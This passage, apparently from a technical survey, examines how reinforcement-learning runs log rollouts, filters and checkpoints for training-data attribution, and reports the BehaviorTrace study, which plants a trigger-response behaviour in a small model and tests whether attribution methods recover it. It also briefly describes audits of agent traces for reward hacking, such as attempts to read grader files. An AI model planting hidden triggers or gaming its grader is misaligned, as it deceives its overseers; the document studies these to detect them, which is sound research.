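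Both of these filters generate rollouts that they then discard. *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) introduces DEPO, which rejects prompts before generating any rollouts. BERT, a small text model, predicts the current policy's success rate on each prompt, and DEPO keeps prompts with predictions between 0.2 and 0.8. For the first 100 steps, DEPO filters nothing and trains the predictor on ordinary GRPO rollouts. After that, it continues training the predictor on rollouts from the prompts it keeps. With a 1.5-billion-weight model, DEPO used 530 GPU hours against 905 for *DAPO*, and the average accuracy was almost the same (39.4% and 39.8%).

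When DEPO rejects a prompt, there are no responses or rewards for it, so nothing can be graded again later. Zhao and colleagues note that some rejected prompts might have produced mixed results. The list of accepted prompts is enough to know what the model trained on, but to reconstruct why a prompt was missing, we would also need its predicted score or the predictor's weights at that step. At BERT's usual size of 110 million weights, each copy of the predictor would take about 440 megabytes, over a thousand times as much as the per-prompt success counts in the sampler discussed earlier.

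*ReNCE* (Zhang and Stratos, 2026) adds permanent removal. Its system generates eight rollouts per prompt and trains on prompts where at most half succeed. If more than 80% succeed (seven or eight), it removes the prompt for the rest of the run. A prompt that the model solves half the time has a 3.5% chance of being removed by luck after any one group of eight, and at a 60% success rate the chance is about 11%. One rollout can therefore decide whether a prompt ever appears again, so the log needs to record each removal, its step and the eight rewards that led to it.

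*ReNCE* also has two details that could trip up anyone rebuilding its training data from the paper:

- If more prompts pass the filter than the batch can hold, the surplus prompts wait for the next iteration, which generates new rollouts for them. Their original groups passed the filter but never trained the model.
- The pseudocode computes the success rate by counting the rollouts that tie for the group's highest reward. If all eight fail with the same reward, the rate comes out as 100%, and the prompt counts as mastered. The surrounding text describes hard prompts as returning later, so the real code probably treats this case differently.

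| Filter | Needed to know what trained the model | Also needed to rebuild the decision |
|---|---|---|
| *DAPO* | Groups in the buffer when updates began | Rewards of every group generated |
| Balanced filtering | Groups in each finished batch | Rewards, limits, visit counts and order of completion |
| DEPO | Accepted prompts and their rollouts | Predicted scores, or the predictor's weights |
| *ReNCE* | Groups in the final batch | Rewards, the list of removed prompts and the surplus carried over |

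A rollout in the final batch may still have contributed nothing to the gradient. *DAPO* describes an optional filter that masks the loss on responses cut off at the length limit. verl's *Rollout Correction* documents another mask, which excludes tokens or whole responses if the sampler's and trainer's probabilities for them differ too much. If the log lists the batch but not the masks, an attribution method would credit text that contributed no gradient.

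Recording every filtering decision takes little space. Suppose a *DAPO* run draws 2,000 prompts to fill 512 places in a batch. Storing the step number, the prompt's identifier, whether it was kept, and 16 one-byte rewards takes about 25 bytes per prompt, or 50 kilobytes for all 2,000.

### Logging before or after the filter

A trainer can log rollouts when it grades them or when it uses them in an update. With *DAPO*'s filter, a log written at grading includes the groups that the filter later drops, but it doesn't show which groups reached an update. A log written at the update shows which groups were used but omits the dropped ones. If each rollout has the same identifier in both logs, joining them gives both the usage record and the history behind the filter's results.

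*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) includes example code that logs during grading by writing a line to a file from inside the reward function. Verma warns that verl often passes this function only the response and the correct answer, so the code has to extract any tool calls from the response text. A logger there may also lack the prompt's identifier or the step number unless someone adds them.

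If a run logs rewards only after filtering, its reward curve can also hide what the model learned. Suppose the model always fails 10 of 100 prompts, solves 50 of them half the time and always solves the other 40. Its average success rate is 65%. Later it always fails 5, solves 25 half the time and always solves 70, so the average is 82.5%. The filter keeps only prompts that the model solves half the time, so the logged average is 50% both times. "Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent", which introduced TracIn, recommends using the loss to choose checkpoints. Someone who used this reward curve instead would conclude that the model had not improved.

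### What verl saves

DAPO, DEPO and ReNCE all built on verl, so its default settings matter here. According to verl's Chinese-language settings guide, *训练配置参数与指标说明*, a run by default sends its metrics to the console and an online dashboard but saves neither rollouts nor weights. The folder for saving rollouts is unset, and the run saves no checkpoints unless someone sets an interval. Tracing is also off by default.

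Once someone sets a checkpoint interval, verl saves the weights, optimizer state, learning-rate schedule and random-number states by default, according to its *Config Explanation*. For models trained with LoRA, verl's *Using Checkpoints to Support Fault Tolerance Training* describes an option to save only the added weights. For a 27-billion-weight model, this reduces the model part of a checkpoint from about 54 gigabytes to 150 megabytes. Saving a copy after each of 1,000 updates would take about 150 gigabytes, so it is practical for such a run to keep the complete series of weights that exact TracIn requires.

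There are three ways to save rollouts, each designed for a different job:

- **The rollout folder.** With a path set, verl saves the results of each round of generation. The settings guide doesn't specify whether this includes groups that a filter rejected.
- **Tracing.** This sends each trajectory to an outside viewer. W&B, which makes one such viewer, explains that it works only with asynchronous generation, and that it traces every sample unless someone sets a limit. Readable text is a separate option, off by default. verl's own tracing guide describes filtering the traces by step, sample and rollout number.
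- **Caching.** verl's *SkipManager* can save the batch that the trainer drew for training, but only at steps listed in advance.

The cache comes closest to a usage record, because it stores the trajectories after the trainer has selected them, but it is meant for skipping slow generation while debugging. When a later run replays a cached batch, verl changes each trajectory's step tag to the current step and matches the groups to new prompt identifiers. If the cache has too few groups, verl reuses some of them. The original cache files are useful for attribution, but a log of the replayed run would show the wrong steps. Turning the cache on also disables some early generation requests in asynchronous training, so it may change the run it records.

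Sampling log-probabilities can also be missing from the logs. By default, verl doesn't have the sampler compute them, and the rollout-correction feature requires turning them on. Even then, they are saved to disk only if the rollouts containing them are saved.

The data order is uncertain too. *Config Explanation* gives 42 as the default shuffling seed, while the Chinese guide lists no default seed. With no seed, each run uses a different order. Both pages are from 2026, so anyone who wants to recompute a run should save the settings and code version it used rather than rely on the manual.

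### What Tinker saves

Tinker, a training service from Thinking Machines, keeps more by default. The company's *RL Training Outputs* lists a file of settings, a record of code changes that were uncommitted when training started, the learning rate at each iteration and a list of saved checkpoints. It also describes a summary line for every trajectory, with its group number, rewards and lengths.

By default, each iteration saves full transcripts for only four groups, which is about 3% of the text if the iteration has 128 groups. The rest have only summary lines, which give the reward and length but not the prompt or the response. The documented fields don't include a prompt identifier either, so these lines don't show what a group contained.

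Tinker also drops groups with constant rewards before training, and these groups don't belong to any iteration. Its metrics include only their total tokens and cost, which are useful for budgeting but can't be used to identify the prompts the filter removed. For example, 80,000 discarded tokens could come from ten long groups or a hundred short ones, and the prompts could have been too easy or too hard.

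For asynchronous training, the log also needs each rollout's policy version. Tinker's summaries have a `sampling_client_step` field, whose name suggests that it records this, but the documentation doesn't define it. In verl, trajectories have step tags, but the asynchronous trainer can make several updates before it sends new weights to the sampler. A tag would need a clear definition, or we might mistake the latest update's number for the version that generated the text. Neither Tinker's nor verl's documentation describes a version for each token.

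The table compares the records needed for attribution with those described in the two systems' documentation. "Not described" means the documentation doesn't mention saving the record, although the code may still save it.

| Record | verl by default | verl with options | Tinker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout text or tokens | Off | Rollout folder, tracing or cache | Four groups per iteration, adjustable |
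| Reward of each trained rollout | Off | Probably with saved rollouts | Yes |
| Advantages | Off | Not described separately | Not described |
| Sampling log-probabilities | Not computed by the sampler | Computed if turned on | Summary statistics only |
| Policy version | Off | Step tag in the cache | A field with no definition |
| Prompts the filter dropped | Not described | Not described | Token and cost totals |
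| Rollouts in each minibatch | Not described | Not described | Iteration and group number |
| Checkpoints | Off | At any chosen interval | A list of those saved |
| Optimizer state | Off | In every standard checkpoint | Not described |
| Settings and code | Settings files | Random-number states in checkpoints | Settings and code changes |

Turning on every logging option in verl would give an attribution method most of its inputs. The filter's history is the hardest input to get from either system, although it takes the least space to store.

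### Resumed runs

When a long run crashes, the software restarts it from the last checkpoint. verl does this by default if it finds a checkpoint. The restart can break the record by resuming with a different data state or by leaving two histories for the same steps.

The *Checkpoint Resume* guide for RLinf, another open-source training library, describes saving the data loader's state so that a resumed run neither skips nor repeats samples. verl's checkpoint guide doesn't list this state, but the caching guide mentions recovering in-progress prompts, so verl evidently saves some of it.

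Resuming a run with an adaptive filter requires the filter's state as well as the position in the prompt list. If a *ReNCE* run resumed without its list of removed prompts, those prompts would all return to the pool. Balanced filtering without its saved visit counts would start again with every count at zero. A DEPO run would need the predictor's weights, and probably the predictor's own optimizer state. If this state were missing, each run would continue with no error message but train on different data from then on.

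Duplicated steps are easy to miss. *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) reports a run that resumed from its checkpoint at update 35 and repeated updates 36 to 40. The run computed 55 updates, but only 50 of them led to the final model. A simple log lists updates 36 to 40 twice, and counting both copies would give every prompt in them double credit. The repeated updates may also use different rollouts, in which case the discarded rollouts never affected the final weights.

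*AutoRL* (2026), a system of AI agents that manages training runs, records the parent of each resumed run and the checkpoint it came from. To reconstruct a model's history, we follow the parent run only up to that checkpoint and then switch to the resumed run. *AutoRL* can also change the grader during training, and it logs the step when each change takes effect and the version of the code behind it. Without that entry, the log could contain two different rewards for the same response with no explanation.

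### Logging only a sample

Verma's first advice is to save every rollout. His list of fields includes the run, the step, the response, each component of the reward and the version of the reward code. If saving everything takes too much space, he recommends saving all evaluation rollouts and only a sample of the training ones. This is sensible for finding reward hacking, where the model exploits a flaw in the grader, because a common exploit will show up in a sample. But it discards most of the rollouts that attribution needs, because only training rollouts update the weights.

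Suppose a run saves a random 5% of its training rollouts, and ten rollouts from the run gave the model an odd habit. The chance that the sample contains none of the ten is $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%. A sample of individual rollouts will also almost never contain a complete group of 16, so nobody can recompute the advantages. Sampling whole groups fixes that, but it can still miss all ten rollouts. It may even be more likely to, because similar rollouts often come from the same prompt and would be saved or lost together.

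A random sample is still good for estimating averages, such as how often the model took a shortcut at each stage of training. It could also supply the training texts for an influence function's curvature estimate. But it isn't enough for AdamW-influence or RL-IF, which follow an effect through every later batch.

The sample also has to be random. Tinker's guide describes a limit of four groups, with no transcripts for the rest. If the four are the first to arrive in an asynchronous run, their transcripts will tend to be short.

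A better compromise is to sample the text but keep a short row for every rollout. The row would contain the step, prompt identifier, group, reward, advantage and policy version, and whether the rollout reached an update. At 40 bytes each, the 4.1 million rollouts in the archived run described earlier would take about 160 megabytes. With this, we could at least count how often each prompt trained the model. (Many runs don't need to sample at all, since even the full tokens take up little space.)

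Logging at scale is possible for agents too. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes training across 147 environments, during which the developers audited their training traces every one to three days. Each audit covered 10,000 to 100,000 sessions, with one record per session containing every tool result, every error and the reason the session ended. The developers searched for signs of cheating, such as attempts to read the grader's files, and checked each finding against the raw event logs. To be used for attribution, these records would still need a link from each session to the updates that used it.

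### What developers have released

*DAPO* announced its training code and a set of 17,000 maths problems with answers. Others can use these to start a similar run, but because of the difficulty filter, the set doesn't show which problems trained the published model.

A few developers release intermediate checkpoints, mostly from pretraining. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) continued training OLMo 2 1B from a public checkpoint at step 1,907,359 that includes AdamW's running averages, optimizer state that most releases lack. The checkpoint comes from the end of the main pretraining stage, long before reinforcement learning, so it can't show which rollouts shaped the later model.

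*PRM-agent-rl-artifacts* is a rare release of training rollouts. It covers three GRPO runs, one with OLMo-3-7B and two with Qwen3-8B, in which the models act in a text-based household or answer questions with a search engine. Each file holds the rollouts from one optimizer step, and each line has a prompt, response and reward. We can therefore tell at which step each rollout was used, which we couldn't learn from a prompt list or the final model. For the runs that reward only the outcome, we could probably recompute the advantages by grouping lines with the same prompt, as long as the files include whole groups.

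However, the release doesn't list any model checkpoints or sampling log-probabilities, and it stores decoded text instead of tokens. It has a usage record, and OLMo's checkpoint has the weights and optimizer state, but neither can supply what the other lacks because they come from different models and different stages of training.

Closed laboratories, including those that make the strongest models, do not publish their internal training logs. These logs may well record far more than open tools do by default, but outsiders cannot check.

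## BehaviorTrace: attribution in a run that stored hashes instead of text

In October 2026, Nautiyal released BehaviorTrace, an open set of tools for testing attribution in reinforcement learning. Nautiyal planted a behaviour with a known cause in a small language model, then checked whether attribution methods could find that cause, and they mostly failed. Some failures occurred because the records held one gradient per training step and a hash (a short fingerprint) of each rollout instead of its text, but others would have happened even with a perfect log.

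### The planted behaviour

Nautiyal first taught Qwen2.5-1.5B to answer the nonsense word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT", using a supervised warm-up of 200 steps on ten examples, and then trained it with GRPO for 1,000 steps. During the first 200 GRPO steps, rollouts with the planted response earned a bonus reward. Nautiyal repeated this with three seeds and otherwise identical settings.

The rewarded rollouts should be the cause, and Nautiyal tested this by removing them in a closely matched earlier setup. The behaviour fell by 0.35, 0.15 and 0.30 in three comparisons, while removing random rollouts lowered it by 0. Few attribution tests have ground truth this good, but it applies to the rewarded rollouts as a group and doesn't show how much any one of them mattered. Because of the warm-up, the model had also begun to learn the behaviour before the bonus strengthened it.

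The test is easy in one respect, because anyone who had the text could search for "QZXBT" and check which matches had a high advantage, which by construction gives nearly the right answer. Even a perfect score would therefore be little evidence that attribution can find causes that don't resemble their effects, which is where it would be worth the effort. A failure is more informative, but it still comes from one small model, one planted token and one training algorithm.

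### One gradient per step

The main method in the tests was GAS, which Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, introduced. It is TracInCP with each gradient divided by its length, so it adds up cosine similarities over the checkpoints:

$$\text{GAS}(z,z')=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\eta_i\,\frac{\nabla\ell(\theta_{t_i},z)\cdot\nabla\ell(\theta_{t_i},z')}{\|\nabla\ell(\theta_{t_i},z)\|\,\|\nabla\ell(\theta_{t_i},z')\|}.$$

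Hammoudeh and Lowd removed gradient length because it can hide the training examples responsible for a prediction. They trained an image classifier on 10,000 pictures of frogs and aeroplanes plus 150 handwritten zeros labelled "aeroplane", and asked which training images made it classify a new zero as an aeroplane. None of the standard methods consistently put the zeros in the top five. The network had learned the zeros so well that their gradients were tiny, so the methods gave them low scores. Once the gradients all had the same length, the top five were consistently zeros.

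Nautiyal applied GAS, TracInCP and a TRAK-style method to the gradients of whole training steps. The table shows precision, the share of a method's top-ranked rollouts that were planted. The last column shows the precision of picking rollouts at random from the first 200 steps. Picking at random from the whole run would give a fifth of that precision, because the first 200 steps are a fifth of the run and contain all the planted rollouts.

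| Seed | Chance | Gradient size alone | GAS | Random picks from the first 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.094 | 0.422 | 0.404 | 0.472 |
| 1 | 0.094 | 0.396 | 0.383 | 0.468 |
| 2 | 0.086 | 0.385 | 0.421 | 0.432 |

GAS scored more than four times chance, but ranking by gradient size beat it on two of the three seeds, even though that ranking uses no target and so can't distinguish "QZXBT" from any other behaviour. A guess based only on when the bonus ended, without the gradients, would have beaten both methods on every seed.

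The methods had found the steps in which the model was learning. Once the bonus stopped, many groups probably had equal rewards and so zero advantages, which would leave little gradient. GAS divides by the gradient's length, which should have removed this difference in size. It may have done about as well anyway because the small gradients in later steps point in no consistent direction.

Within the first 200 steps, every method was at chance because the run recorded one gradient per step, which gives every rollout in a step the same score. If a step used 16 rollouts and 7 were planted, all 16 tie, and no choice of target or formula can separate them. Nautiyal recommends working out the best achievable score before setting a threshold for success, which would have exposed this limit in advance.

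Saving a compressed gradient for each rollout would have avoided the ties. If each step used 64 rollouts, the run produced 64,000. At 8,192 four-byte numbers per rollout, the compressed gradients would take up about 2.1 gigabytes, less than one copy of the model's weights at two bytes per weight.

The local-buffer baseline imitates Hu and colleagues' approach of attributing within one round. Over the whole run it scored zero, because it selects a window late in training, long after the bonus ended, that contains no planted rollouts. Within the first 200 steps it gives everything the same score, so it performs exactly at chance. Neither result measures how well round-by-round attribution works, which would require scoring each early round's rollouts against that round's own updates.

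### Hashes instead of text

To score rollouts separately after the run, we need their gradients, and we can't compute those without the tokens. We have no practical way to recover a long text from its hash. But because the same text always produces the same hash, we can still use hashes to check whether two rollouts were identical, match rows in different logs, or confirm that a repeatable sampler has regenerated a rollout exactly.

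Nautiyal therefore generated new responses from the checkpoint at step 100 and tested whether their gradients could separate responses with the planted behaviour from those without it. The measure was AUC, the probability that a random response with the behaviour scores higher than a random one without it, so 0.5 is chance. After a correction for fluency, both GAS and gradient size beat chance on seed 2, but each failed to do so on one of the other two seeds.

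Sampling new responses from the same checkpoint also reversed one seed's result. In two extra draws, from the checkpoints of seeds 0 and 1, GAS scored 0.446 and 0.526. Nautiyal had registered the evaluation in advance, so the result didn't change because of trying different measures until one worked. The confidence intervals reflected little of this variation because they came from resampling the responses within a single draw.

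If the run had stored the original text, part of this instability would disappear, though the differences between seeds would remain. The rollouts that trained the model are a fixed set, so they would not need to be redrawn.

The new responses are also poor substitutes for the early rollouts. By step 100, the model gave the planted response about 82 to 93% of the time. Suppose that in a group of eight, rollouts with the planted response earn 1 and the others earn 0. If seven succeed, GRPO gives each success an advantage of 0.38 and the one failure −2.65. Early in training, when perhaps one in eight succeeded, that single success would have had an advantage of +2.65. So the planted rollouts with the most influence on the model probably came from early training, which the step-100 responses don't represent. This also helps explain why gradient size is such a strong baseline in GRPO, where dividing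 by the group's standard deviation gives the rarer outcome an advantage of larger magnitude. Nautiyal notes that the effect may differ under PPO.

Saving the text would have taken little space, as in the larger archived run described earlier. If a run like Nautiyal's had 64,000 rollouts of 200 tokens each (both figures are guesses), the token IDs would take up about 51 megabytes and 32-byte hashes about 2 megabytes. verl's *Trace Function Usage Instructions* warns that tracing can produce dozens of gigabytes a day, but those traces record the inputs and outputs of function calls in long conversations with tools.

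Another, much simpler method is to read the training text, which is impossible if the run stored only hashes. Rosser and Lee tested this method on supervised training data. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which make a model misaligned in other areas too, with 6,000 harmless ones. For each method, they removed the 6,000 highest-ranked examples and retrained the model. The share of misaligned answers was 18.7% with no removal, 13.9% with random removal, 12.2% with the gradient method EK-FAC, and zero when a language model read and scored each example.

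### Problems that better logs would not have solved

When nearly every response contains the planted word, the model assigns a low probability to responses without it. Containing the behaviour is then almost the same as being probable under the current model, so any score that rises with probability will seem to detect the behaviour. Nautiyal ranked responses by fluency, measured as average log-probability per token, without using gradients. On all three checkpoints, this ranking did at least as well as every gradient method in the same draw.

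The correction fits a straight line between score and fluency within each group and keeps only what the line doesn't explain, so the effect of a curved relationship could remain. Nautiyal also compared pairs of responses with similar fluency, but only seed 2 had enough pairs for a useful test. The confound was weaker at the checkpoint where the behaviour was least common, so saved rollouts from earlier steps would probably have helped, though the comparison would still have been necessary.

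An early version of the compressed gradient left out the weights that mattered for the planted behaviour. Qwen2.5-1.5B uses the same table of weights to read input tokens and choose output tokens, with one row per token. Many methods skip this table to save computation, and can then miss much of what the model learned about one unusual token. Complete logs don't prevent this mistake, but someone with the saved tokens and weights could redo the calculation correctly. That would be impossible if the log kept only the faulty compressed gradients.

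**Too many irrelevant tokens.** The gradient of the planted tokens alone aligned with the target's gradient on all three seeds, but only when Nautiyal built the target from responses in which the behaviour occurred. Artificial text with the planted word added didn't work as a target, and neither did the gradient of the whole response.

A long response may show the behaviour in only one or two tokens. Suppose the planted token contributes 1 to the dot product with the target, and 99 other tokens each contribute 0.3 or −0.3 at random. The sum of those 99 contributions typically has a magnitude of about 3, which is large enough to hide the planted token's contribution.

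Yu and colleagues found the same dilution in their tests on invented facts. On one dataset, keeping only each document's ten highest-scoring tokens raised the recall of a plain gradient dot product from 0.01 to 0.30, even with the usual loss. Repetition made attribution harder. TRAK's recall on the made-up functions fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1 as the number of documents stating each fact grew from 1 to 50. This suggests attribution could be difficult in reinforcement learning, where thousands of rollouts may teach the same thing.

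The token-level result is promising, but Nautiyal presents it only as a lead, not a working method. A single odd word is close to the ideal case for a token-level method. Flattery, for example, may be spread over a whole response, with no small set of tokens to pick out. Yu and colleagues also tested only one-token answers, and warn that this leaves out the dependencies within long rollouts.

Even the strength of the planted behaviour varied widely between the three seeds. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) point out that standard methods ignore this kind of randomness, and propose predicting how the distribution of outputs over training runs depends on the data. Their method helps more with planning the next run than with explaining a past one.

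Attribution isn't always this unstable. *From Behavior to Provenance* (2026) traced the behaviour of models for tabular data back to the synthetic tasks that trained them. Across different seeds and checkpoints, TracIn's rankings had a stability score of 0.80, which rose to 0.84 when scores were combined for tasks generated by the same mechanism. TRAK's score rose from 0.78 to 0.84. A stable ranking may still be wrong, and stable methods can disagree with one another.

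Noise can also make a good method look bad. Vary and colleagues separate the randomness of retraining from the randomness of the attribution method. If $\lambda$ is the variance of the retraining noise divided by the variance of the true effects, and $R$ is the number of retrainings averaged for each altered dataset, then

$$\text{measured correlation}=\frac{\text{true correlation}}{\sqrt{1+\lambda/R}}.$$

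For ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 they estimated $\lambda$ at 3.43, so a true correlation of 0.5 would appear as 0.24 with one retraining and 0.39 with five. Two retrainings per dataset were enough to estimate the noise and correct for it. Liu and colleagues could use the same correction to find out how much noise lowered RL-IF's correlations.

BehaviorTrace has a similar difficulty, because two draws per checkpoint can't separate the variation between draws from the variation between training runs. Several draws from each of several more runs could separate them. Until someone does that, the results don't rule out a weak signal in whole-response gradients, but they show that one run and one draw can't establish it.

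Nautiyal knew that the behaviour had a removable cause. Ordinary behaviours may not have one, because their causes may be spread over the whole dataset. Rosser and Lee fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on about 25,000 examples, with access to all the training text, and studied seven behaviours, including bold formatting and telling users that their feelings are valid. For each behaviour, they removed the 10% or 25% of examples that an attribution method ranked highest, then retrained. Except for refusals, this was generally no better than removing random examples.

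Only about 0.2% of the examples used "valid" together with words like "feeling" or "concern", but removing the top 10% of examples didn't make the model say it any less. Stripping the bold markers from the training text didn't reduce bold formatting either. Training on coding problems alone also brought out most of the behaviours, though some more weakly. Rosser and Lee suspect that earlier training had already taught the model many of these habits as part of an assistant's character, and that almost any fine-tuning in a chat format would bring them out. If so, no particular fine-tuning examples are responsible for these habits, and no log of that stage could identify any.

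Other cases are more encouraging. Goodfire's *probe based data attribution* studied a version of OLMo 2 7B trained on pairs of better and worse answers. This version complied with harmful requests when they came with a formatting instruction, such as a word limit, although the previous version had refused. Filtering the preference data that the method identified and retraining reduced the behaviour. So whether removal works seems to depend a lot on the behaviour, and a planted one is a favourable choice.

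### The checklist

Nautiyal turned these problems into six checks for anyone reporting attribution results in reinforcement learning. The right-hand column lists what each one requires.

| Check | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Compare the method with gradient size alone | The length of each rollout's gradient |
| Work out the best achievable score in advance | Which rollouts count as correct, and which must share a score |
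| Confirm that the compressed gradient covers the relevant weights and tokens | A list of what it includes |
| Build the target where the behaviour occurs | The text of responses that show it |
| Compare with fluency and control for it | Token log-probabilities |
| Repeat with several seeds and draws | More training runs and new responses |

A thorough log of one run could supply every item except the last. The comparison with gradient size is probably the best place to start, since it takes almost no extra computation once the gradients exist and was enough to overturn the most impressive result here.

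### A run that was really two runs

Nautiyal also had to discard a training run. It was supposed to start from the beginning, but it silently resumed an interrupted attempt from a checkpoint. The output folder then held checkpoints and lists of planted rollouts from both runs. A simple test of whether the model had trained did not detect the problem.

This is easy to do by accident when someone reuses a folder name for a new experiment, because Trinity-RFT, like verl, can continue from the latest checkpoint it finds (*Configuration Guide*).

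Two checks caught the problem. Before training, the code looks for existing checkpoints and accepts them only if the user meant to resume. After training, it compares the number of rollouts with the expected number, which is steps × prompts per step × rollouts per prompt. For 1,000 steps with 8 prompts per step and 8 rollouts per prompt, that is 64,000. If a run resumed from step 400 and counted only its own rollouts, the total would be 38,400. If the earlier attempt had reached step 450 and both attempts wrote to the same log, steps 401 to 450 would appear twice and the total would be 67,200.

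The rollout count alone can't rule out a mix-up. If the earlier attempt had stopped exactly at its step-400 checkpoint, the combined log would contain the expected 64,000 rollouts, and only the check for existing checkpoints would reveal the problem. With a difficulty filter like *DAPO*'s, the number of rollouts per step varies, so the expected total has to come from the filter's records. Writing a unique run identifier into every checkpoint, rollout record and label file would be safer, because it would make a mixed folder obvious regardless of the totals.

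## Which questions can be answered from incomplete records

A gap in the log can make one attribution question impossible to answer and leave another untouched. Counting how often a prompt trained the model takes no weights at all, and a few checkpoints are enough to show roughly when a behaviour appeared. The table gives the smallest record that can answer each of five questions. (The curriculum is the sequence of prompts that the run's sampler and filter chose.)

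| Question | Least record needed | Method | What a gap does to the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which prompts did the run train on? | Prompt identifiers of the groups that reached each update | Counting | Some uses go uncounted; a bare prompt list gives only candidates |
| Which steps moved the target? | Weights before and after each stretch of steps | Evaluate the target function at each checkpoint | The stretches get longer |
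| Which rollout in a step mattered? | Weights before the step, and each rollout's tokens, advantage and sampling log-probability | Dot product of each rollout's gradient with the target's | A missing rollout gets no score; a single gradient for the step gives all its rollouts the same score |
| What would removing a rollout have changed at the end? | The same, plus every later batch, with weights and optimizer state at each step or a way to recompute them | AdamW-influence or MAGIC if later rollouts stay fixed; RL-IF or reruns if they can change | One missing batch affects the scores of all earlier rollouts |
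| What would removing a prompt have done to the curriculum? | The sampler's rule, seed and state, and every result it read, including those of discarded rollouts | Rerun the sampler without the prompt, then rerun training | Without the discarded results, even the immediate effect is unknown |

The rollouts within a step are easiest to score during training, when the buffer and the weights are already in memory. Shu and colleagues score them at this point in I-PPO.

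The two questions about removal concern a run that never happened, so even a perfect log can only support an estimate. Checking that estimate requires retraining. Liu and colleagues needed 256 retraining runs to measure the effects of deletions over two rounds on FrozenLake.

### Order lost

If we know which rollouts trained the model but not when, we can still count them and compute TracInCP scores weighted by those counts. We can't use AdamW-influence, MAGIC or RL-IF, which need the later batches in order.

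The random seed is sometimes enough to reconstruct the order in which training examples were used. Nie, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer*, trained a 27-billion-parameter model on worked examples of table-processing tasks. The training file had 1,600 examples for the eight-step tasks, but training used only 800 of them, in 100 updates of 8 examples each. They identified those 800 by reconstructing the seeded sampler's choices, then checked the result by adding up the tokens in the selected examples. The total matched the 493,030 tokens recorded in the training log.

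The matching token total is good evidence that they found the right 800 examples, since a different seed would pick a different set and almost certainly give a different total. It doesn't test the order, because the sum is the same in any order. In their runs on four-step and sixteen-step tasks, which used every example equally often, the total would have matched under any seed. Logging a token total for each update would be a much stronger check and take only a few bytes.

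The reconstruction worked because the sampler's choice of prompts didn't depend on the model. With a difficulty filter, the seed gives only the order in which prompts reached the filter. Even in the simpler case they reconstructed, Nie and colleagues couldn't recover the exact launch arguments, the number of GPUs that shared the computation, or the examples used in any failed earlier attempts.

*LocusRL* (Luan, Xin and colleagues, 2026) studies language models that learn to play Connect Four. The settings for the first batch of runs requested ten updates. Records show which examples were available, between 1,120 and 1,125 per run, but the logs of which examples each run used, and in what order, are missing. The paper therefore reports the number of completed updates and the order of the examples as unavailable, and does not infer them from later runs.

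This caution seems right, because settings are poor evidence of what a program did. In another of their experiments, the settings specified 200 episodes, but the training loop did not use that value, and each run trained on only 20 games. Seeds can be misleading too. Some of their evaluation seeds depended on Python's built-in hash of a name. That hash changes every time the program starts unless someone fixes a particular setting, and nobody had recorded that setting.

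When the order can't be rebuilt, policy versions can narrow it down. A rollout generated by the weights after update 40 can't have entered an update before update 41. If the system also discards rollouts whose weights are more than four updates old, the rollout can only have entered updates 41 to 45.

Checkpoints can also bound a score. Suppose the run used a rollout once between two checkpoints, and the dot product of its gradient with the target's is 3 at the first and 1 at the second. If the dot product fell steadily in between, the rollout's TracIn score is between 1 and 3 times the learning rate. That range may be narrow enough to show that the rollout was not a major influence.

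### Rollouts lost

Researchers can answer many questions from rewards without any text. Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026) investigated why models improve so slowly on some maths prompts under GRPO in *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* They trained a model with half a billion weights on 1,023 prompts, with eight rollouts per group, and repeated the run with five seeds.

Slow prompts produced mixed rewards, and so contributed to an update, in only 2.14 steps per run on average, compared with 3.13 for ordinary prompts and 5.26 for easy ones. This difference does not fully explain their slow improvement. Each of the 156 prompts in this analysis had a usable update in at least one of the five runs, and 35 of them had at least as many as the average ordinary prompt and still improved slowly. The rewards also showed that GRPO's division by the standard deviation did not shrink the updates from slow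 prompts, since the scaling factor was about 17% larger for them than for easy prompts.

Another explanation is that the correct responses to slow prompts contain little worth learning, perhaps because the model reached the right answer by bad reasoning. Chakma and colleagues couldn't test this because they hadn't stored the responses. Storing the token IDs would have taken about 400 megabytes per run, assuming each run made the twelve passes over the prompts specified in its settings and responses were at most 1,024 tokens long.

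We can regenerate lost rollouts exactly only with the original weights, seeds and a repeatable sampler. If any of these is missing, we can still load a saved checkpoint and sample new responses to the same prompt. These samples show what the policy tends to produce, but not which responses the run trained on.

Let $G$ be the gradient that a prompt's group contributed at some step, and $\bar G_k$ the average gradient of $k$ new groups sampled from exactly the same weights. The new groups have the same expected gradient as the original one, but they are independent of it. If one group's gradient has variance $\sigma^2$, then

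$$\mathbb E\,\|\bar G_k-G\|^2=\Big(1+\frac1k\Big)\sigma^2.$$

More sampling shrinks the $1/k$ part, which comes from chance in the new groups. It cannot reduce the remaining $\sigma^2$, which comes from chance in the original group.

Resampling a group of rollouts can be an unreliable way to find out whether the original group contributed to an update, even with the correct checkpoint. Suppose a model solves a prompt one time in eight. There is then a 34% chance that all eight rollouts in a group fail and produce no policy gradient. If we sample one new group to infer whether the original contributed, we get the wrong answer 45% of the time.

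Chakma and colleagues tested one checkpoint twice, sampling 32 new responses per prompt each time, and listed the prompts that it solved at most 10% of the time in each test. About a fifth of the listed prompts appeared in only one of the two lists. Lists from separately trained models disagreed only slightly more, so most of the apparent difference between training runs came from sampling.

Each of 218 hard prompts earned no reward in at least one training run, but in a later test with 128 attempts per prompt, the model solved 116 of them at least once. Someone who had only the later test results might wrongly conclude that those 116 prompts had supplied successful rollouts to every run. For example, a prompt with a 2% success rate has a 15% chance of at least one success in a group of eight attempts but a 92% chance in 128.

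New rollouts are still the right data for some questions, such as how often a checkpoint takes a shortcut or which prompts would help if training continued from that checkpoint. They can also test whether a suspected cause is plausible. The responses that Nautiyal regenerated for BehaviorTrace were useful for this, but they couldn't replace the training rollouts.

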